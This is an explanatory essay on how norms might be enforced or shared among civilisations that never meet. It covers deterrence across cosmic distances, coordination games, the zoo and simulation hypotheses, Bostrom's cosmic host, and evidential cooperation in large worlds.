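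These limits depend on dark energy behaving as ΛCDM assumes. Ord explains that if it weakened enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, there might be no finite limit on the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reviews evidence from surveys of galaxies and exploding stars that the density of dark energy has recently fallen. One model fitted to the data gives a 93.8 percent probability that the universe will eventually collapse, but that figure depends on the model's starting assumptions, and in the best-fitting version the universe does not collapse. Much of the evidence in an earlier analysis came from 194 relatively nearby exploding stars, although newer data favour a change in dark energy even when no exploding stars are included.

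Deterrence would be little different even if the universe stopped expanding. Punishing a violator a billion light years away takes at least 2 billion years. For the penalty to keep even 13.5 percent of its weight after that delay, the violator would have to discount the future by no more than one part in a billion each year.

### Confirming a plan to act together

An enforcer too weak to act alone must be confident that others will join it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows how hard it can be to establish that confidence by exchanging messages. In a version with two enforcers, East and West, each gains 10 if both act against a violation. An enforcer loses 12 if it acts alone or if there has been no violation, and earns 0 if it stays out. Violations are uncommon, and only East can see them.

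When East sees a violation, its transmitter automatically sends West a message. West's transmitter automatically confirms it, East's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each enforcer knows only how many messages its own transmitter has sent.

If West hears nothing, there has probably been no violation, so West stays out. Suppose East has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost or West's confirmation was. A lost message is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. East therefore expects West to stay out with a probability of at least 50.25 percent and would lose about 1 on average by acting, so East stays out too. West can work this out, so if it has sent one confirmation and heard no more, it stays out for the same reason.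 The argument repeats for any number of messages. After a hundred confirmations, both know that there has been a violation and each knows that the other knows, but the violation is still not common knowledge and neither acts.

Geurts's point about limited reasoning applies here, since real agents might stop worrying after a few confirmations. The problem would also be avoided if East sent one message, West acted on receiving it, and nobody confirmed anything. East would then expect West to act with 99 percent probability, and would gain 9.78 on average by acting. West would gain too, because it would know that East acts whenever it sends the message. However, the two would need to share this plan beforehand, and independent civilisations might not. If they knew that "stealing is bad" is the focal answer, they would know what to punish, but not whether to act on a first report or wait for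 a reply that could take thousands of years.

### Why sharp categories are easier to enforce

Enforcers may also disagree about whether a violation has occurred. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is a particular problem for rules that depend on a threshold. Suppose a norm requires two countries to sanction any government that kills more than 1 percent of its civilians. Each country makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the percentage killed, and neither wants to impose sanctions alone. The table gives one country's payoffs in a numerical example from the paper.

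| | The other imposes sanctions | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Impose sanctions | 4 | 0 |
| Do not | 2 | 4 |

With these payoffs, a country should impose sanctions only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. But if its own estimate is at the threshold, the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. Imposing sanctions is then worth 2 on average and refraining is worth 3, so the country refrains. The other country can anticipate this, which makes it reluctant to act on estimates slightly above 1 percent, and the same reasoning then applies to successively higher estimates. In computer simulations, such thresholds drifted until everyone always imposed sanctions or nobody ever did.

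A rule against any use of chemical weapons does not unravel in this way. Suppose that governments use them in 20 percent of cases, and that each country's test is wrong 5 percent of the time. A country with a positive test can be 79 percent sure that the other's test was also positive. Imposing sanctions is then worth about 3.2 to that country and refraining about 2.4, so both countries have reason to follow the rule.

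The tests must be fairly accurate, which is a problem for observers in different star systems. If each test were wrong 20 percent of the time, a country with a positive result could be only 50 percent sure that the other country had one too, and neither would act. Hoffman and colleagues write that thresholds can work if enforcers commit themselves in advance, as automatic machines could, or if they do not need to act together. For example, each civilisation could refuse to trade with anyone it considered too dishonest, whatever the others did.

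Critch's norm against stealing is only partly categorical. Whether the owner gave permission can be a yes-or-no matter, but expectations about control can be more or less settled. A norm of mercy towards the weak has a similar problem if protection depends on how much a being can suffer, which also varies by degree. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this is why human rights depend on species membership and not on intelligence or sentience. A sharp category is easier to enforce, but it can exclude beings who deserve protection as much as those it includes.

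### The zoo hypothesis as a test case

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested that we have not found other civilisations because they deliberately avoid contact with Earth, perhaps treating it as a nature reserve. This explanation, called the zoo hypothesis, requires all of them to keep the same rule. The rule is clear, since any message or visit would break it, but a single defector is enough to end Earth's isolation. Punishing the defector afterwards would not make humans forget what they had learned.

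In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan tested whether one early civilisation could pass such a rule on to all the others. He compared the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next with the distance between them. If the second appears 10,000 years after the first but 30,000 light years away, it can develop its own customs before it hears from the first. Forgan ran a simple model of the galaxy 10,000 times for each of five sets of assumptions, with between 100 and 10,000 civilisations, and the chain of influence from one civilisation to the next broke repeatedly. It also broke at least once in each of 30 runs of a more realistic simulation in which civilisations were rare.

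Even if the chain is broken, a very long-lived early civilisation might spread a common rule by reaching newcomers directly. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) counted how many groups would form if each newcomer joined the first established group whose signals reached it in time. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 1 million years, more than 1,000 civilisations still formed about three groups. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilisation was its own group in populations of up to about 300.

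In simulations with 500 civilisations, the civilisations formed a single group only if their average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. One ancient civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Forgan concludes that a galaxy-wide club would probably need civilisations that last several million years and emerge no more than a few million years apart.

These are simple models, and nobody knows how many civilisations exist or how long they last. They also test whether a rule can spread by communication, whereas a focal norm could arise independently in groups that had never made contact. But the zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation to follow the norm, and recognising it would not be enough to make them all do so. Forgan expects separate groups to hold different views about the rights of other beings when they meet, and thinks that if a single rule does prevail, some groups most likely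 imposed it on others.

The astronomer Steven Soter's 2005 cosmic quarantine hypothesis gives enforcers a stronger motive. It proposes that established civilisations contain any newcomer that starts to colonise aggressively, because the newcomer could eventually threaten them. They do not need every civilisation to obey, provided they can stop those that don't.

Even so, the enforcers would have to be nearby. Suppose a newcomer 1,000 light years away starts expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. By the time the enforcers see this, its territory extends 100 light years in every direction. If they immediately send ships at half the speed of light, the ships reach the edge of the territory 1,500 years later, when it extends 250 light years. At the density of stars around the Sun, a territory that size would contain about a quarter of a million stars.

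## Observers, simulators and agents who never meet

Whoever made our world, or keeps it enclosed, would not have to cross interstellar space to punish anyone in it. When a commenter on Critch's essay pointed out that no powerful being had come to make humans behave better, Critch replied that Earth might quite likely be inside an observed simulation or vivarium. Beings outside it could then see us as more or less of a threat depending on how we treat sentient life here.

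### Simulations and vivaria

A vivarium is an enclosure for living things. Critch uses "simulation" only for a computer world built to imitate another world, and "digital vivarium" for one built as a home for new life, perhaps for entertainment or exploratory science. If a programmer created digital creatures with 13 tentacles that resembled nothing the programmer believed to exist, those creatures would not be a simulation of anything. Critch thinks we are more likely to be in a vivarium than a simulation, because far more worlds are possible if they don't have to match an original.

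Another commenter replied that our world seems to follow from simple laws of physics, and that its makers probably ran it to learn what such laws produce. Critch answered that a world can have a cause even if nobody had a reason to make it, just as reproduction creates organisms without reasoning about them. Neither argument settles the matter, which depends on how many worlds of each kind somebody runs.

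A simulator could avoid most of the difficulties of enforcing a norm across space. It could inspect any event, trace it to whoever was responsible, and pause the program while it decided what to do. No time would pass for the violator between the theft and the penalty, so the delay in the deterrence condition would be zero. The keeper of a physical vivarium, such as a sealed-off region of space, would have less power, because it would see only what its instruments showed and its signals would still need time to cross the enclosure.

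But a simulator also has a reason not to use its powers, since an accurate copy of a history must include the thefts that happened in it. Critch suggests that someone who discovered they were in a simulation might carry on as before to help its makers, whereas someone in a digital vivarium might look for instructions from its creators. A vivarium's keeper has no original to match, so can intervene without making anything less accurate.

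In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their own evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. According to *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Bostrom has defended a probability of about 20 percent for the third, and the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested roughly 25 percent.

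*Nick Bostrom on technology* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom considers how uncertainty about being simulated might affect conduct. If no civilisation can be sure that it is not in a simulation, each must allow that its simulators might reward or punish it on moral grounds. Even an unsimulated civilisation would then have a reason to behave ethically, and this would strengthen every other civilisation's reason to do so.

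Suppose a civilisation thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is in a simulation, and a 5 percent chance that its simulators, if it has any, would punish theft. Stealing then carries a 1 percent chance of punishment, so the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the gain to deter theft. But simulators might instead punish restraint. If there is a 4 percent chance of that, stealing raises the risk of punishment by only 0.2 percentage points, and the penalty would have to exceed 500 times the gain. If the two chances were equal, no penalty would deter theft.

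A recognised norm could help to break that tie. If "stealing is bad" is the cosmic focal answer, someone guessing what unknown simulators want has some reason to expect them to punish people who steal rather than people who don't. The reason is weak, because a simulator could give that answer in a matching game without caring whether anyone steals.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about what kind of superintelligence humans should build, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could exist. The last column of the table gives the direct power each kind of host would have over Earth.

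| Ground for expecting a host | Who would belong to it | Direct power over Earth now |
|---|---|---|
| We may be in a simulation | At least one simulator | Potentially complete |
| The universe may be infinite or immensely large | Advanced civilisations, most of them very far away | None for those beyond reach |
| Some theories of physics imply many universes | Civilisations in other universes | None, unless they simulate us |
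| Some religions describe a powerful deity | The deity | Potentially complete |
| Humans may create superintelligence | That superintelligence | None yet |

An infinite universe that is much the same everywhere would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Yet Bostrom considers it arguably unlikely that the part we can observe contains any besides ours. Someone could therefore be almost certain that a host exists but doubt that any of its members could punish a theft on Earth.

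Bostrom suggests that a host could influence places it doesn't control. It might do something in its own region that distant agents care about, but only if it predicts they will behave well. If those agents know this, they have a reason to behave well even though nobody can reach them. The agents might also come within the host's reach later, by meeting a more advanced civilisation or by creating a superintelligence that joins the host.

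Bostrom argues that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. The prudential reasons depend on how our conduct affects what happens to us or to things we care about. The moral reasons do not, and Bostrom offers three possible grounds for them:

- Cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what morality is.
- Ordinary moral duties of cooperation and deference might extend to the host. Bostrom compares us to a new immigrant, who may have a moral reason to obey even a mildly harmful law that they could break undetected.
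- If there are moral truths independent of anyone's wishes, the host's members may know them better than we do, since they far surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge.

If any of these grounds is sound, a norm could bind us without enforcement. But each needs more than the host's power. A gunman has power over his victim, but that doesn't give the victim a duty to obey. The immigrant's duty depends partly on the new country having some legitimate authority. The argument from superior knowledge requires that moral insight grow with intelligence and that we guess correctly what the host believes.

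Deferring to the host might also conflict with following the cosmic focal norm. In Critch's game every being's answer counts equally, but Bostrom allows that the host's norms might give more weight to members with more resources or power. A host made up of conquerors could permit the exploitation of weaker beings even if most beings in the cosmos would answer "bad".

### The inference from silence

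Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much the lack of any intervention on Earth counts against the existence of enforcers. Let *s* be the probability that willing and able enforcers, if they existed, would have stayed silent until now. If there are none, silence is certain. Someone who starts with probability *h* that such enforcers exist should therefore change it to

*hs* / (*hs* + 1 − *h*)

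| Initial probability of enforcers | After silence, if *s* is 90% | If *s* is 50% | If *s* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

If we start with even odds that willing enforcers exist, their silence barely lowers those odds if they would stay silent nine times in ten, but makes their existence improbable if they would stay silent only one time in ten. The commenter's inference is therefore strong only if willing enforcers would probably have done something we could recognise by now. An enforcer who had quietly prevented a worse crime would have seemed just as silent to us.

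The length of the silence matters less than one might expect, because silence is no evidence against enforcers who never intervene. Suppose that half of all possible enforcers never intervene with young civilisations, and that the other half have a 10 percent chance of intervening visibly in any century. After 50 silent centuries, someone who began with even odds that enforcers exist should still give them a probability of about 33 percent. The active kind had only about a 0.5 percent chance of staying silent that long, so more than 99 percent of the remaining probability belongs to the inactive kind.

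Silence is therefore better evidence of what enforcers are like than of whether they exist. The commenter eventually settled for this more modest conclusion, saying that if we do have observers, they at least don't care enough to intervene. An enforcer who never acts is no better than none for somebody who is suffering now, but it matters to somebody considering a crime whether the enforcer will act later.

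### Why a willing enforcer might wait

Distance and a shared rule of non-contact, as in the zoo hypothesis, could explain silence from other civilisations but not from a simulator. Bostrom suggests that a simulation's purpose may rule out interference. He also describes parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally give the child a serum that guaranteed it. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy while still caring a great deal about the decision.

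A simulator could also make up for some harm later, since Bostrom thinks it might be able to continue the lives of beings who died in the simulation. Some people who seem to suffer might have no experiences, if the simulator did not model them in enough detail. These possibilities make a simulator's silence more compatible with benevolence, but anyone who relied on them could excuse almost any cruelty.

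In the exchange with the commenter, Critch also suggested that even if we are not in a simulation or vivarium, our descendants may one day meet aliens who judge us for mistreating sentient life. The commenter expected the first powerful aliens we meet to be more pragmatic and expansionist than humans, and thus unlikely to care about such mistreatment. Expansionists would certainly be overrepresented. If 1 percent of civilisations expand, and each of these reaches 1,000 times as many places as a civilisation that doesn't, about 91 percent of encounters will be with expansionists. It is less clear that they would be indifferent to cruelty, because Critch argues that civilisations need norms of mutual respect to grow large.

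Critch's most distinctive explanation is that cosmic norms limit their own enforcement. If it is bad for one civilisation to take another's resources by threat, it should also be bad to use threats to make it give up its values. Critch reasons that civilisations can belong to meta-civilisations, which have their own norms for how members should treat one another, and concludes that cosmic norms leave some room for local ideas of goodness. Another reader guessed that if beings were asked whether to follow their own moral sense or the cosmic answer, the focal answer would be to follow their own.

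Critch's earlier essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) adds that the norms probably give civilisations time to work out what they endorse, because everyone would prefer a fair chance to discover the rules before having to follow them. It also proposes that aliens should get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth.

Tolerance is a plausible reason not to conquer a civilisation for having unusual customs, but a much less convincing reason to leave the victims of those customs without help. The beings a civilisation exploits are not exploring their own idea of goodness, and they might consent to a visit that their exploiters would refuse. An enforcer who respects boundaries at every scale has to weigh the civilisation's boundary against the boundaries of those it harms, and Critch's argument does not show that the civilisation's boundary always comes first.

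The commenter also objected that if Earth has simulators or caretakers, they are more to blame than we are for the terrible things that happen here. Humans cause a lot of the suffering, but much of it comes from scarcity or things outside our control. This objection is strongest against beings who created those conditions and could easily relieve them. It doesn't prove they are absent, since they may be cruel, indifferent or bound by some duty we don't know about. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes they will enforce a norm of mercy. Either they are breaking the norm themselves, or it requires much less of the powerful than people who are suffering need.

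### Three routes to a shared norm

A 2026 commentary on the cosmic host distinguishes three ways civilisations might come to share norms. In the first, contact, they observe one another and interact repeatedly, as people do on Earth. They can retaliate, but they may be able to verify only what happens near their shared border, so it would be hard to check a promise about how a civilisation treats beings deep inside its territory.

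The second route is for a civilisation to influence places it does not control, which probably takes fewer resources than ruling them. Long delays make it hard to bargain over each case, so the civilisation would do better to settle on a general policy in advance. If one side is much stronger, the other may follow its wishes out of fear alone, which is closer to domination than to a norm.

Civilisations that reason similarly may make similar choices, and each can take this correlation into account when deciding what to do. This requires no contact, and it is the only route open to civilisations that can never affect each other. The commentary treats it as the most speculative route, since radically different beings may reason differently.

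### Cooperation between similar reasoners

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) explains this route with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who cannot communicate each choose between cooperating, which gives every other player $2, and defecting, which gives the defector $5. Each player receives $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting.

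If the players know that they think in similar ways, my cooperation is evidence that the others have reached the same conclusion. Let *d* be the amount by which my cooperation raises the probability that any one of the other 19 cooperates. Cooperating is better for me if 19 × 2 × *d* is more than 5, which requires *d* to be above about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called such cooperation superrationality, and its application to a very large universe is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

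My choice does not cause anyone else's. According to causal decision theory, I should consider only what my action causes, so I should defect. Under evidential decision theory, I should consider what my action is evidence for, and therefore cooperate if my choice is correlated strongly enough with others' choices. This argument for cooperating does not require anyone to detect or punish defectors, but it has no force for someone who accepts only causal reasons.

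Oesterheld lists five things that an agent needs in order to take part. It must:

1. care about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or experiences;
2. care about what happens in places where other cooperators live;
3. have values that others can work out in enough detail;
4. be able to help others' values in turn;
5. be better off under the resulting compromise than without it.

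These requirements are demanding for civilisations that know nothing about each other. A being that cares only about its own planet gains nothing from distant cooperators. But Oesterheld qualifies the fourth requirement, because help does not have to return to the agent that gave it.

In one of his examples, players stand in a long line, and each can either cooperate by giving $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody knows their own position. I can never repay the player before me, but cooperating is still worthwhile if it makes that player sufficiently likely to have cooperated too. If *d* is now the increase in that probability, I should cooperate when 5*d* is greater than 2, so *d* must be above 40 percentage points.

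The same reasoning might restrain a powerful civilisation that discovers a much weaker one and is tempted to destroy it and take its resources. If it spares the weaker civilisation, that is evidence that stronger civilisations facing the same choice will spare it in turn. This gives it a selfish reason to show mercy, whereas the insurance argument gave beings a reason to call exploitation bad but little selfish reason to show mercy themselves.

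This reasoning does not restrain a civilisation that knows it is the strongest. In the line of players, the first has nobody behind them and gains by defecting. If everyone knows their position, the second player can work this out and defects too, and so on down the line. Oesterheld notes that players could avoid this by committing themselves before they learned their positions, or by always following the policy they would have chosen then. Civilisations might also hide from each other so that none could be sure it was the strongest. But a civilisation that already knows it is invincible, and has made no such commitment, still has no reason of this kind to be merciful.

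### Choosing the same compromise

Agents who want to cooperate without talking also have to settle what to do for one another. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody can communicate or enforce an agreement. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer from economics, could be a focal point. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have had without a deal. This outcome depends on what everybody wants and can do, so identifying it is much harder than agreeing that "stealing is bad".

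In the model, cooperation can also fail among agents who accept evidential reasoning, because a civilisation that believes nearly everyone shares its values has little to gain from trade. When a civilisation compromises, its choice is evidence that others with the *same* values are compromising too, and it regards their concessions as a loss. Suppose that, by the civilisation's standards, each cooperator with the same values gives up 1 and each cooperator with different values provides 3. If a fraction *q* of cooperators have different values, compromise is worthwhile only if 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so *q* must be above 25 percent.

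Some cooperators might also do better by making a separate compromise among themselves. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable for this reason. He finds that a stable outcome always exists under certain assumptions, including that outsiders respond to a breakaway group by choosing, from the options that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group. If outsiders instead go back to pursuing their own interests, there may be no stable outcome. When two parties cooperate, they can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so an alliance of the strong could harm weak beings outside it.

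This model has no explicit threats, but threats could still affect it. If agents imagine how a real negotiation would go, they might give more to those who could have made credible threats. Treutlein leaves open which outcome they should assume would follow if they reached no deal. Assuming one that reflects threats can leave some players worse off than if everyone had followed their own interests.

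### Norms that agents reach by argument

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch proposes that civilisations with no contact could agree on norms by reasoning about one another. In earlier stories about such agreements, civilisation A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on without end. Critch thinks arguments or formal proofs would serve the same purpose with much less computation. They would also let a civilisation consider what is acceptable to acausal society as a whole (all the civilisations that reason about each other this way), without bargaining with one imagined partner at a time.

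The infinite regress is avoidable because of a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "everyone in the group keeps the norm", and let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose each member keeps the norm if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*, and that all of them can prove that everyone follows this rule. Then:

1. If *x* is true, so is "□*x* implies *x*", because an implication with a true conclusion is true.
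2. So a proof of *x* can be extended into a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
3. By the members' rule, a proof that □*x* implies *x* leads all of them to keep the norm, which makes *x* true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that □*x* implies *x*.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
6. By the members' rule, everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma shows how conditional goodwill can become cooperation without any member having to simulate another or go first. But it assumes that the members already have the cooperative rule and can prove that the others have it. A computer program might prove this by reading another program's code. Civilisations in different parts of the universe can't inspect each other in this way, so they could at most argue that beings like themselves would probably adopt the rule.

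One reader objected that giving up simulations could leave a civilisation with fewer partners. If two civilisations could simulate each other, each could see what the other was doing and respond in kind. A civilisation that relies on arguments alone can cooperate only with those whose choices it can predict from its own reasoning, and there may be few of them.

Critch thinks that norms about respecting boundaries are good candidates for this process, and that moral philosophers have long been doing something like it. He doesn't expect the norms to compel everyone to obey. Humans often treat each other badly despite them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and follow them automatically.

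### Whether exclusion is a sanction

Agents who never meet can still refuse to help one another. Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate on the basis of correlated reasoning can safely exclude those who never do, because this rule excludes no cooperator. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) makes a similar point about causal decision theorists, who would not help in return. Oesterheld considers any stricter exclusion risky, since a cooperator that looks for excuses to exclude others has evidence that they are doing the same to it.

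Exclusion is sometimes a form of enforcement. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that civilisations could promote a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, as in an embargo. Withholding benefits from exploiters is a sanction if they would have received those benefits had they not exploited others. It could deter an exploiter who expected it and valued the lost benefits.

Exclusion from evidential cooperation is usually less like punishment. The cooperators never see what a particular agent does, so they can only decide in general which kinds of agents to help. An agent that defects loses mostly because its choice is evidence about what similar agents do, and it would lose this even if nobody had a policy of excluding anyone. This resembles the automatic penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road, except that here the agent's choice doesn't cause the loss. One advantage is that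 pretending to cooperate achieves nothing because, as Oesterheld points out, an agent that only makes a show of goodwill has evidence that others are doing the same.

Exclusion also affects beings that have violated no norm. An animal cannot reason about distant cooperators, so it fails Oesterheld's test, just as a ruthless conqueror does. Cooperators have no direct reason of this kind to help it, but they may have an indirect one, because the compromise gives weight to everything that cooperators value, including the welfare of others. A civilisation with no interest in animals could therefore have a reason to treat its own animals well if enough cooperators elsewhere cared how they lived.
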